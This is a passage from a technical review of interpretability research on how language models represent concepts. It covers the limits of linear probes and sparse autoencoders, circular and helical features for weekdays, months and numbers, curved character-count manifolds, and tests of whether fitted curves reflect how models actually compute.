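Barin-Pacela and colleagues give an example with a million concepts, 100 of them active at once. Using the bounds of Garg and colleagues, they estimate that non-linear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000. A typical model has 4,096 dimensions, enough for non-linear recovery but not for linear recovery. The two estimates are rough because the formulas leave out constant factors. The linear limit also applies to an SAE's encoder, since Garg and colleagues proved that adding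 a bias and an activation function such as ReLU to a linear probe barely increases the number of features it can read.

However, the linear bound covers the worst combination of concepts. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, shows that if the directions are random, the dimensions needed for a typical combination grow in proportion to the number of active concepts, not its square. With a million concepts and no noise, Vompa's formula guarantees that 4,096 dimensions are enough to read about 26 active concepts at once, with every reading within 0.5 of the truth 99% of the time. But the directions in real models are not random. Vompa notes that "Christmas" and "December" may point in similar directions, which helps a probe when the two concepts occur together but not when a text is about Christmas in July.

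Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared linear probes, SAEs and sparse coding on new combinations of concepts, using artificial data with 50 to 10,000 concepts. Sparse coding is an older method that searches separately for the best sparse combination of directions for each activation. When they gave it the true directions, it was about 97% accurate for every number of concepts. When it had to learn the directions, it was 92% accurate with up to 500 concepts, compared with 83% for a linear probe, but it was less accurate than the probe with more concepts. SAEs had no consistent advantage over linear probes for any number of concepts.

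The main problem for the SAEs was that they had learned the wrong directions. Replacing their encoders with the slower search, while keeping their directions, hardly improved recovery. With 5,000 concepts, only 3% of the units that a TopK SAE activated were the right ones. (The abstract in the conference proceedings blames the encoder instead, but the full text's experiments support the explanation about directions.)

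The differences were small on real models. Across eight text-classification tasks on Gemma-2-2B, average accuracy was 95.8% for sparse coding, 95.6% for linear probes and 94.6% for TopK SAEs. None of these tasks held out combinations of concepts, so the failure on new combinations has so far appeared only in artificial data.

### Hierarchy and time

A standard SAE computes every unit's score at once, so two units with similar directions can both respond to the same part of an activation. A matching-pursuit SAE, which Barin-Pacela and colleagues describe in an appendix, picks the unit with the highest score, subtracts its contribution and repeats this on what is left. This suits hierarchies because the first units tend to capture a broad category and later ones finer distinctions.

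The disadvantage is that it never revises an earlier choice. Suppose an activation contains two features with strengths 1 and 0.8, and their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5. The first step assigns the stronger feature a strength of 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.4, which leaves only 0.6 for the other.

Standard SAEs also ignore the order of tokens. The training loss adds up a separate penalty for each token, and Lubana and colleagues show that this amounts to assuming that the concepts at one token are independent of those at every other. In Bayesian terms, the penalty R corresponds to a prior probability for the strengths z₁ to z_T at T successive tokens:

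P(z₁, …, z_T) ∝ exp(−λ Σ R(zₜ)) = Π exp(−λ R(zₜ))

A prior that is a product of separate terms assumes that tokens are independent, but an activation depends on the text before it. Lubana and colleagues found that the preceding 500 tokens can account for up to 80% of an activation's variance. Activations also become more complex as a text goes on, while the prior assumes the same sparsity throughout.

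Temporal Feature Analysis, an alternative to standard sparse autoencoders (SAEs), splits each activation into a part predicted from earlier tokens and a new part, and requires only the new part to be sparse. On Gemma-2-2B, it reconstructed activations about as accurately as standard SAEs. In stories, the predicted part grouped tokens by event, while standard SAEs mostly grouped them by word. In "The old man the boat", where "man" is a verb, the predicted part reflected the correct reading, but the SAEs reflected the misleading one.

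Some of the smoothness is built in, because the predicted part is a weighted average over earlier tokens, which tends to change slowly. The match with events is better evidence, since an average alone would not place the boundaries between events correctly. The method still assumes that the new parts are independent of one another, which Lubana and colleagues concede may be wrong.

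## Circles, helices and other curves in language models

A sparse autoencoder tends to split a curved feature among many units, so one way to find curves is to group those units back together. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, did this with GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, and with Mistral 7B. They found the days of the week and the months of the year arranged in circles. They also needed a test for whether a two-dimensional shape is a single feature or two separate ones, since any two one-dimensional features can be plotted against each other.

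### What makes a feature irreducible

Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into parts a and b in one of two ways:

- **Separable:** the parts are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). Their example is the latitude and longitude of places.
- **Mixture:** the feature's values fall into two groups that never overlap, and one group needs fewer dimensions. Their example is the breed of a dog, if each breed has its own direction and only one is active at a time.

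A feature that cannot be split in either way is irreducible. Real activations are noisy, so each condition becomes a score. The separability index is the lowest mutual information between a and b over all rotations. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit inside a thin band around a straight line. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

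On the ideal weekday circle, with all seven days equally common, the mutual information never falls below 1.95 bits. A thin band can hold two of the seven days, so the mixture index is 0.29. Three dog breeds at the corners of a triangle would have an index of 0.67, and points spread evenly around a whole circle would have an index of about 0.22. So a mixture and a circle differ in degree. Taken literally, the mixture condition would make seven exact points reducible, since any two of them lie on a line. Engels and colleagues concede that their scores measure a "possibly subjective" degree of reducibility. The scores are also purely statistical and don't show whether the model uses the feature as a unit.

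### Weekdays and months

Engels and colleagues sorted about 25,000 autoencoder units from one layer of GPT-2 into 1,000 clusters by the similarity of their directions. They rebuilt the activations from each cluster alone and scored the resulting shapes. The days of the week ranked 9th, the years of the twentieth century 15th and the months 28th. The GPT-2 shapes are closer to cones than circles, because the radius of the circle varies with how strongly the feature is active. In Mistral 7B, "weekend" appeared between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January.

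An analyst using one-direction probes would have found a good detector for each day but a poor scale for the day number, as on the ideal circle, and could reasonably have concluded that the model has seven separate features. Unlike seven separate features, a circle suggests a way to add days, by turning through an angle.

Engels and colleagues tested this on every combination of a starting day or month and a duration, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is".

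| Model | Weekday problems correct (of 49) | Month problems correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-2 has the circles but can't do the arithmetic, so finding a circle does not show that a model calculates with it. In the two larger models, Engels and colleagues intervened on the activation at the day's token. They reduced it to its top five principal components (the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most) and trained a probe with two outputs to predict the cosine and sine of the day's angle. They then moved the activation to the angle of a different day and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all prompts.

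In early layers, this intervention changed the answer almost as effectively as copying in the whole activation from a prompt about the other day. It usually worked better than copying all five components. This is strong evidence because the intervention supplied only an angle and removed whatever else the activation contained about the day. Tests at points all over the disc in Mistral showed that the answer depended mainly on the angle.

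They also repeated the intervention using the plane from the autoencoder clusters, which they had found without weekday labels. At layer 8 of Mistral, the new answer scored 2.01 higher than the old one on average, compared with 2.58 higher for a probe fitted directly to the prompts. When both were applied two layers earlier, the plane still gave a lead of 2.32, while the fitted probe gave none. The fitted probe had apparently picked up details specific to layer 8.

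The answer also lies on a circle. Engels and colleagues took activations from a later layer of Mistral and subtracted what the starting day and the duration could each explain separately. The remainder formed a clear circle ordered by the correct answer.

It is unclear how common such features are. Engels and colleagues inspected roughly 2,000 clusters in Mistral and found no other obviously interesting and clearly irreducible features. They don't know whether these features are rare, whether most have more than two dimensions, or whether the clustering missed them. Even the weekday circle may not be a continuous curve. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) finds that it behaves more like seven discrete states.

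### The number helix

Whole numbers seem a much better case for a straight line. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three models add two numbers between 0 and 99. GPT-J, an open model from 2021, got 80.5% of the 10,000 problems right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama-3.1-8B 98.0%. In GPT-J, the first principal component of the activations rises almost in a straight line from 0 to 99. But the activations also repeat with periods of 2, 5 and 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore model the activation for a number a as

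h(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

where C is a fitted matrix. With one period this is an ordinary helix, a circle that advances along a line as it turns. With four periods it has one linear part and four circles, or nine functions in all.

Each circle works like a clock face, on which adding two numbers means adding their angles. For 27 + 45, the angles are:

| Period | Angle of 27 | Angle of 45 | Sum | Meaning of the sum |
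|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 180° | 0° | The answer is even |
| 5 | 144° | 0° | 144° | Dividing it by 5 leaves 2 |
| 10 | 252° | 180° | 72° | Its last digit is 2 |
| 100 | 97.2° | 162° | 259.2° | It is 72, or 172 |

The circles complement one another. On the circle of period 100, 72 and 73 are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a little noise could cause one to be mistaken for the other. On the circle of period 10, they are 36 degrees apart, but 72 and 62 coincide. The linear part can separate 72 from 172, which coincide on both circles.

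A network stores cosines and sines, not angles, so to add two angles it has to multiply:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

For the last digit of 27 + 45, this gives (−0.31)(−1) − (−0.95)(0) = 0.31, which is the cosine of 72 degrees. No linear map of the two activations can compute these products, so a non-linear part of the network must compute them. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the last token. The feedforward blocks in layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the angles, but they conjecture that it uses identities like the one above.

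They tested the shape by replacing the activation for one number with a fitted version of the activation for another and measuring how much the score of the new correct answer rose. The table gives the best result over GPT-J's layers. Each fit compresses the activation to eight or nine numbers.

| Task | Whole activation | Helix | Circles without the line | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
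| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Is a odd or even? | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition and subtraction, the helix does better than even the nine principal components, which capture more variation in the activations than any other nine directions. The degree-nine polynomial includes a straight line as a special case, but it can change direction at most eight times, too few to follow a last digit through ten cycles. When Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a helix to numbers in a shuffled order, it had no such effect, so the formula isn't so flexible that it fits any data. On three of the other tasks, the principal components did better than the helix, which suggests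 that the models also represent numbers in ways the helix doesn't capture. In Llama-3.1-8B, the best of the three models at addition, the helix for the sum had a weaker effect, so that model probably uses other methods too.

GPT-J's mistakes fit the clock picture. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were exactly 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high, so the last digit was usually right.

A one-direction probe would not have revealed any of this, because it would have succeeded. A straight line fitted to the first 50 principal components of GPT-J's number activations had an R-squared of 0.997, and few analysts would look further. But when Kantamneni and Tegmark added numbers by their positions on that line, fewer than 20% of sums up to 100 came out right, while GPT-J itself got more than 80% right. The numbers from 0 to 99 have a variance of 833, so leaving 0.3% unexplained means a typical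 error of about 1.6. That is small for most purposes but too large for exact addition, where an error of more than half a unit can give the wrong answer.

Linear probes have also led researchers to underestimate how precisely models represent numbers. Earlier studies could recover values only roughly, and some took this as a sign that the representations were imprecise. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) compared four probes on the input vectors that models assign to the numbers from 0 to 999: a linear probe, one that predicted the logarithm, one that assumed binary digits and one that assumed sine waves. Each number has only one vector, so they had to test the probes on numbers the probes hadn't been trained on. The sine-wave probe recovered the exact number almost every time in most models, and its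 accuracy was zero on shuffled vectors. They also took four vectors that this probe misread in a small Llama model and adjusted them to fit the wave pattern. This reduced the model's error rate on additions involving those numbers from 17.6% to 13.0%.

The sine-wave probe can also assume the wrong shape. It did badly on OLMo 2 32B, an open model that gets only 0.05% of additions wrong, so the model presumably represents numbers precisely in some other form.

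Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, extended the test to activations inside six models, using ordinary sentences about topics such as times, medicine and cooking. Sine-wave probes were more than 90% accurate in most cases and did worst mainly in the first and last layers. Probes trained on ordinary sentences also worked on artificial arithmetic prompts, but those trained on the prompts did not generalise to ordinary sentences.

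### Counting characters along a curve

A linear probe's success was also misleading in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studied how the model continues text with a fixed line width. If lines are 50 characters wide and 42 are used, the model should start a new line before "aluminum". It receives tokens, not characters, so it must compute the current line's length, the document's line width and whether the next word fits.

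A linear probe applied after the model's second layer predicted the number of characters so far with an R-squared of 0.985. But the average activations for the 150 possible counts form a twisting curve, and it takes six dimensions to capture 95% of their variation. The curve helps to explain how the model uses the count, but describing it does not necessarily make a probe more accurate. If the counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, an R-squared of 0.985 would mean a typical error of about five characters, and a classifier with a separate output for every count had the same typical error.

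The model has to compare the current count i with the line width k. An attention head does this by taking a dot product between a vector from the current token and one from an earlier token. Here the earlier token is the last line break, where the model stores the width. If the model represented each quantity as a single number, the dot product would be proportional to i × k. It would be larger for a width of 150 than for a width of 50 at every count, with no peak near the end of the line.

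On a circle, the head can turn one set of positions relative to the other. Suppose each character takes up 2 degrees and the head turns the counts forward by 8 characters. The dot product is then

cos(2° × (k − i − 8))

which peaks when exactly 8 characters remain, whatever the line width. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do something very similar. Before the head's transformation, vectors for counts and widths have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. Afterwards, each count lines up almost perfectly with a slightly larger width. One such head cannot distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, so the model combines several heads with different offsets.

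A curve also fits more distinguishable values into a limited space. To keep 150 counts a fixed distance apart on a line, the model would need some activations to be far longer than others. Transformers also rescale activations before each block, which removes most differences in length. On a circle of radius 1, every activation has the same length, but neighbouring counts are only 0.04 apart. With two more dimensions, the curve can wind as it goes round:

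(cos θ, sin θ, cos 5θ, sin 5θ) / √2

Every point still has length 1, but neighbouring counts are now 0.15 apart. As a result, some distant counts become similar again. Two points 72 degrees apart have a cosine similarity of 0.65, compared with 0.31 on the plain circle. Gurnee and colleagues observed this rebound in the real model and call it ringing. They also showed that it appears whenever one squeezes many points into a few dimensions while keeping only near neighbours close together. The number helix involves a similar trade-off, with fast circles that separate neighbours and slow ones that separate distant numbers.

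Two interventions support the account. Removing the six-dimensional subspace substantially worsened the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the count within that subspace changed whether the model broke the line before "aluminum".

The final decision to break the line, by contrast, is close to linear. Late in the model, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word occupy nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. A boundary derived from average activations predicted line breaks with an AUROC of 0.91. A linear probe is therefore a reasonable choice for predicting the break, even though the character count behind that decision lies on a curve.

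Gurnee and colleagues first trained one-dimensional regression probes, which "turned out poorly". This was partly because of the shape they assumed, but also because some of their labels mixed up quantities that the model represents separately, and because they did not expect the model to store the line width only at line breaks. They made progress after looking at units from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Ten of these units were active, each over a different range of counts, which suggested that they were pieces of a single curve.

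### A sphere for the night sky

Specifying a place in the sky takes two numbers, one more than the circles and curves so far. Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, looked for a sphere in seven open models with 32 to 235 billion parameters. They used 188 objects, including bright stars and all 88 constellations, in 25 prompts such as "the closest constellation to X is". They trained a linear probe with three outputs to predict each object's coordinates on a unit sphere from the top eight principal components, and tested it on an object left out of training.

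In six of the seven models, the probe explained 65–85% of the variation at the best layers, with a median error of 12 to 21 degrees. Random guessing would give a median error of 90 degrees, and a typical constellation has a radius of 10 to 15 degrees.

An analyst with one-direction probes would probably have tried astronomers' two coordinates, declination and right ascension, the sky's versions of latitude and longitude. Declination would have looked linear because it closely follows height along the sphere's axis. Right ascension jumps from 360 degrees back to 0, so a linear probe on an ideal sphere with evenly spread objects would explain only 56% of its variation. The analyst might have concluded that the models represent declination well and right ascension poorly, even though the poor fit for right ascension comes from how astronomers number the sky.

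Berdnikov and Liokumovich checked whether a flat map could explain their result. They modelled the distances between objects' activations as a weighted sum of the distances along each coordinate of a sphere and of a flat map. The weight on right ascension was zero or negative, so they found no sign of the flat map's seam. They also found no consistent link between a star's distance from Earth and its distance from the centre of the sphere.

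The sphere depends heavily on the wording of the prompts. With general prompts, such as "X was first observed by", it almost entirely disappeared from the top eight components. Berdnikov and Liokumovich chose the wording of their final prompts partly because it worked better, so the headline figures make the result look somewhat stronger than it is.

It isn't clear what the models use the sphere for. When asked directly for coordinates, the models that can reason before answering placed most of the stars and other non-constellation objects within 1 degree, far more accurately than the probe did. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the only model in which the probe found almost no sphere, placed over 70% of these objects within 1 degree. Judging this model by the probe alone would therefore have underestimated what it knows about the sky.

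### Concentric codes

Circles, helices and spheres all lie in flat subspaces, so a few linear outputs can read them once the analyst knows the right coordinates. In 2024, *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* reported onion-like codes in small recurrent networks that are harder to read. The network gives each of 30 tokens its own direction and marks a token's position in the sequence by the size of its vector, much as 3.72 stores three digits in one number at different scales. To read the sequence, an analyst has to find the largest contribution, subtract it and then look for the next.

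On networks with 64 hidden units, linear probes and small neural network probes both failed to decode the whole sequence, while a probe designed to peel off one layer at a time was almost perfect. A researcher who tried only the first two might have concluded that the network had not stored the sequence, although it could repeat 97% of sequences without error. Even a neural network probe's failure is therefore weak evidence that information is absent.

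The researchers also tried to edit the stored sequence in two ways. One replaced the linear subspaces for randomly chosen positions, and the other changed a single token by adding a vector scaled to its position. The table gives the share of attempts that produced the intended sequence.

| Hidden units | Linear subspace | Scaled by position |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 87% |
| 512 | 91% | 95% |
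| 1,024 | 100% | 94% |

The scaled intervention also worked on the largest networks, which give each position its own linear subspace. The researchers suspect that scaling can reproduce the effect of these networks shutting off their channels one after another. An intervention can therefore succeed even when it assumes a shape the network doesn't use.

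## Whether the fitted curve belongs to the model or to the analyst

Analysts drew every curve described so far by averaging the activations for each value and fitting a curve through this finite set of averages. "The days form a circle" can therefore mean three things: that the seven averages lie near a circle, that the points between them on the curve represent something (Monday evening, say, or uncertainty between Monday and Tuesday), or that the model computes by moving around the circle. Each claim needs its own evidence. Comparing shapes by stress, for example, is evidence only about whether the averages lie near a circle.

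### Seven days and the gaps between them

Gupta and colleagues tested whether the gaps between the days mean anything, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. They put each day into 20 sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train" and averaged the layer-2 activations at the day's token. They joined the seven averages with a periodic cubic spline, a smooth closed curve that passes through every point. To steer to position u on the curve, they replaced the activation h with

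h + σ(u) − c

where σ(u) is the point on the curve and c is the average for the day in the sentence. When u is another day's position, this is ordinary steering with a difference in means. Everywhere else, the target comes from the spline.

The researchers moved around the curve in equal steps and recorded how much the model's output changed. If the curve were a continuous scale, each step should change the output by about the same amount. Instead, the output hardly changed near each day's position on the curve and changed rapidly in between.

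They also calculated how strongly a tiny change at layer 2 affects layer 28. This sensitivity had seven minima, one at each day, and the low regions extended inwards and outwards from the ring like spokes. Earlier studies had found that natural activations tend to lie in regions of low sensitivity, so the pattern suggests that the model's activations rarely fall between the spokes.

The effect is larger for changes along the ring than for changes in all directions combined. Along the ring, the gaps were 3.7 times as sensitive as the days in Llama, 6.7 times in Mistral 7B and 1.3 times in GPT-2 XL. For all directions combined, the ratios were only 1.12, 1.30 and 1.01. The seven-part pattern weakened but remained when Gupta and colleagues excluded the day names from the output. They also acknowledge that nobody fully understands why such plateaus arise or whether low sensitivity reliably indicates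 natural activations.

A more direct approach is to look for inputs that land in the gaps between days. Engels and colleagues had noticed that phrases such as "early morning" shift a day's activation towards the previous day and later times shift it towards the next, which suggested the ring might represent time continuously. Gupta and colleagues found the same shifts with 22 clock times, but none exceeded 6.3 degrees. Neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and on a true weekly clock the hours of one day would cover nearly all of that distance. Almost all the variation between clock times (99.8%) lay outside the plane of the ring. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

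Sentences that express uncertainty between two days also leave the gaps in the ring mostly empty. Gupta and colleagues wrote sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" and read the activation at the full stop. If the ring encoded doubt between two days, evenly balanced sentences should produce activations midway between them. Instead, the activations stayed close to one day's spoke or the other's and moved inwards. For days two apart, the average distance from the centre fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the ring's radius, while the angle to the nearest day hardly changed. Five other ways of expressing doubt, including percentages, gave the same result, although for neighbouring days the two clusters were too close to separate cleanly. An analyst who averaged the two clusters would have got a point in the gap, where there are few activations.

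In natural text, activations for the days of the week form seven separate clusters once the shift caused by the preceding text is removed. Gupta and colleagues used 32,799 web excerpts that end in a day's name. Activations for the same day were scattered by 0.65 of the ring's radius, and neighbouring days were 0.90 of the radius apart, so the activations seemed to fill the gaps between days. The researchers then replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six days and subtracted the average of the seven versions. The scatter fell to 0.23 because the preceding text had mostly shifted the whole ring without turning it.

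Some of this clustering is unsurprising, because the activation comes from a token that names exactly one day. The uncertainty test is more persuasive because it takes the activation from a full stop, which doesn't name a day.

### Why steering near the output looks smooth

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, reached a more favourable view of the same ring in the same model. They asked the model questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged the layer-28 activations for each correct answer. They fitted one curve through these averages and another through the model's average output probabilities. They then steered the model from one answer to another, either along the activation curve, which they call manifold steering, or along a straight line. Probability moved steadily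 from each day to the next along the curve, but jumped between days that are not neighbours along the straight line. The straight path also took the outputs further from the output curve, with a cumulative distance of 0.93 compared with 0.34.

The smoothness partly reflects how close layer 28 is to the output. If w_Monday and w_Tuesday are the rows of the final matrix that score those two days, then, ignoring a final rescaling step, the odds between them after the last layer satisfy

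log(p(Tuesday) / p(Monday)) = (w_Tuesday − w_Monday) · h

A gradual change in h therefore changes the odds gradually, whether or not the intermediate activations ever occur. The analyst also sets the order of the days. Between Monday and Thursday, the spline passes through the averages for Tuesday and Wednesday, so the model should name those days in turn. A path through seven unrelated points in calendar order would have the same effect.

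The jumps under straight-line steering may even be evidence against the days lying on a flat circle. If they lay on an ideal circle, a straight line from Monday to Thursday would pass through the sectors for Tuesday and Wednesday, and a seven-way linear classifier would output all four days in order. The jumps suggest that the days occupy more than two dimensions near the output, somewhat like separate directions.

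Wurgaft and colleagues also report that distances between days along the activation curve correlate at 0.99 with distances along the output curve, compared with 0.89 for straight-line distances between activations. But a high correlation is easy to get with seven ordered points. On a perfect circle, for example, even straight-line distances correlate at 0.99 with distances along the circle.

Their reverse experiment is better evidence. They searched for activations that would make the outputs follow the output curve, without using the activation curve in the search. The resulting path matched the activation curve with an R-squared of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. The two shapes seem to correspond near the output.

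Gupta and colleagues repeated their own measurements on these arithmetic questions. Steering the day's token at layer 2 again produced steps, while steering the final token at layer 28 produced smooth changes. Since the questions were the same, the difference must come from where they steered. The contrast in sensitivity along the ring was 3.6 times, close to the 3.7 times in the ordinary sentences.

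The choice of prompt still matters because it determines which curves exist. In the arithmetic questions, day names receive 74% of the next-token probability, compared with 2% in the ordinary sentences. The final token of a question therefore carries an answer, while the day's token carries the starting day. Steering the starting day produced the right new answer about 70% of the time up to layer 14, but never by layer 22. Steering the final token had no effect until layer 18. The answers could form a smooth curve near the output even if the seven starting days are discrete near the input.

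### Belief manifolds

Weekdays are a hard case for a continuous curve because no input means a day halfway between Monday and Tuesday. The mean of a list of numbers, however, can take intermediate values. Sarfati and colleagues, whose lists of random numbers illustrated linear field probing earlier, use the term "belief manifold" for a curve that a model's activations move along as its estimate of a quantity changes. In Llama-3.2-1B, they found one such curve for the mean of the numbers and another, roughly perpendicular, for their standard deviation, a measure of spread.

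The goal of one steering experiment was to move the model's estimate of the mean from 300 to 500 while keeping the standard deviation at 100. Adding half the difference between the mean activations for 300 and 700 made the predicted distribution much too wide, while moving along the curve kept the standard deviation close to 100. This experiment was also done at the last layer, so it does not show how earlier layers would treat intermediate points.

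The widening is not inevitable. The logarithm of a bell-shaped distribution is a downward parabola, and averaging the parabolas for 300 and 700 gives

½[−(x − 300)² − (x − 700)²] = −(x − 500)² − 200²

The constant 200² does not change the probabilities, so the halfway point should have a mean of 500 and the same width as before. The curvature presumably comes from the final rescaling step, or from unlikely numbers whose scores do not follow the parabola exactly.

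The model's activations also do not always move along the curve when its estimate changes. Sarfati and colleagues gave the model 1,000 numbers with a mean of 300, then switched to a mean of 700. The model's predicted mean adjusted quickly, but its predicted distribution widened and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. The activations therefore left the curve for a standard deviation of 100 and returned to it at the other end. Although lists with a mean of 500 produce activations on the curve, the curve does not show how the model updates its estimate.

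Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, predicted a shape before looking for it. They trained small transformers on sequences from a hidden Markov process, which moves at random between hidden states and emits tokens as it goes. An ideal observer keeps a list η of probabilities for the hidden states and, after seeing token x, updates it to

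η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾)

where T⁽ˣ⁾ holds the probabilities of emitting x while moving from each state to each other state. With three hidden states, every η is a point in a triangle. For the process they chose, the points that can occur form a fractal, a pattern with gaps at every scale.

A linear regression from the activations to the ideal observer's probabilities recovered the fractal. It also recovered it when Shai and colleagues fitted the regression on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the probabilities among the inputs, the regression mapped every activation to the centre of the triangle, so it could not have produced the fractal from arbitrary data.

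A second process helps rule out the possibility that the geometry only mirrors the output. It has 36 possible belief states, many of which predict the same next token. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between the ideal beliefs (R² = 0.95) much better than distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). The full geometry appeared only when Shai and colleagues combined activations from all layers. A regression cannot show that the network uses these beliefs, but here real inputs do produce the intermediate points.

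### A circle that the model does not add with

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B computes the month six months after August by adding 6 to 8, August's number, to get 14, and then converting 14 to February. It does not turn halfway round a circle of months, the method that a circular arrangement suggests.

They first used interchange interventions to locate the step where the model combines its inputs. Just before the feedforward block of layer 18, a small subspace at the last token held the starting month, and swapping it between prompts changed the answer as predicted. After that block, the swap mostly failed, and a subspace for the answer appeared. A probe could find the circle of months at the month's own token, but at the last token it could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, after the model had already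 combined its inputs.

Copying activations between tasks shows that the intermediate result is the ordinary sum. When Feucht and colleagues copied the answer subspace from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Copying from "six months after August" into an addition problem tended to produce 14 (or sometimes 114). The intermediate result also distinguishes 3 from 15, which would be the same point on a circle of twelve months because both mean March.

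The addition does use circles, but their periods include 2, 5 and 10, as in the number helix, not 12. Feucht and colleagues trained probes for these periods on ordinary addition and used them to steer answers about months, days and hours. They had to amplify the circular components tenfold, which suggests that these features may not fully control the answer. They also traced most of the layer's contribution to 28 neurons. Switching those neurons off reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the layer's other feedforward neurons reduced it only to 86%.

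The earlier interventions on weekdays are still valid. Replacing a day's angle changed the answer because the ring records which day the question mentions. The model can read the day from the ring and then add in ordinary numbers. A successful intervention on a shape therefore shows that the model uses the information stored there, but not that it calculates by moving along the shape. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and only forward addition, and they did not work out how the model converts 14 to February.

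### Circles from word statistics

If the model does not add with the circle of months, why is there a circle at all? Word statistics are enough to produce one. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from how often two words occur near each other, relative to chance:

Mᵢⱼ ≈ log(Pᵢⱼ / (PᵢPⱼ))

Here Pᵢ and Pⱼ are the frequencies of the two words and Pᵢⱼ is the frequency with which they occur together. For months, M depends almost entirely on the interval between them, so it can be written as C(i − j). A matrix of this kind turns a wave into a multiple of the same wave:

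Σⱼ C(i − j) cos(2πj/12) = λ cos(2πi/12), where λ = Σₖ C(k) cos(2πk/12)

The same holds for the sine, with the same λ. Simple word-embedding models, which give each word one fixed vector, approximately learn the patterns with the largest λ. When the association between months fades smoothly with the time between them, the yearly wave has the largest λ of any wave. Its cosine and sine place the months on a circle, and faster waves add ripples. Historical years do not wrap around, so they form an open, rippled curve.

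Karkada and colleagues proved this for word embeddings and found that the predicted shapes also match activations in large language models. The months formed a circle in the right order even after the researchers deleted every entry pairing two months from Wikipedia's co-occurrence statistics (they left out "May", which has other meanings). Seasonal words such as "ski" and "beach" preserved the circle, but number words, which have no season, could not.

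In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) found the months arranged in a circle inside a network that never had to answer a question about dates. The network received only a list of which of 10,000 common words occurred in a passage, compressed the list to 1,000 numbers and rebuilt it. The circular arrangement saves space because the network can use "December" to help rebuild "Christmas". When they gave the network more dimensions, the months moved to nearly perpendicular directions and the circle disappeared.

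These results favour reading the months as twelve separate features whose arrangement comes from the text. On this reading, the averages and their order belong to the model, and the analyst adds the arcs between them. But a model could learn a circle from text and then compute with it, so knowing where the shape came from doesn't tell us whether the model uses it.

### Testing a fitted curve

An analyst should first check whether real inputs occupy the space between the averages. If the quantity is continuous, the analyst can leave some values out, fit the curve and see whether the missing values fall on it. Wurgaft and colleagues also studied a network that predicts video frames of a car trying to leave a valley, where the car can be at any position. When they steered the network's activations along the fitted curve, the car moved smoothly up the hill. Steering along a straight path instead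 produced blurred or ambiguous cars. These images are better evidence than the 0.99 correlation that Wurgaft and colleagues report between this network's activations and outputs, because they calculated the "outputs" from distances between activations.

Interventions can then test whether the network uses the shape. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to say in which direction one American city lies from another. Each pair of cities occurred only once, so the network could not derive a map from how often cities occur together. Linear probes still recovered the coordinates of cities they had not been trained on. Keeping only the two map directions lowered the network's accuracy from 97.9% to 93.2%, while removing them lowered it to 22.4%. For a shape in a middle layer of a language model, the analyst should also intervene early enough for later layers to process the change, since almost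 any path looks smooth near the output.

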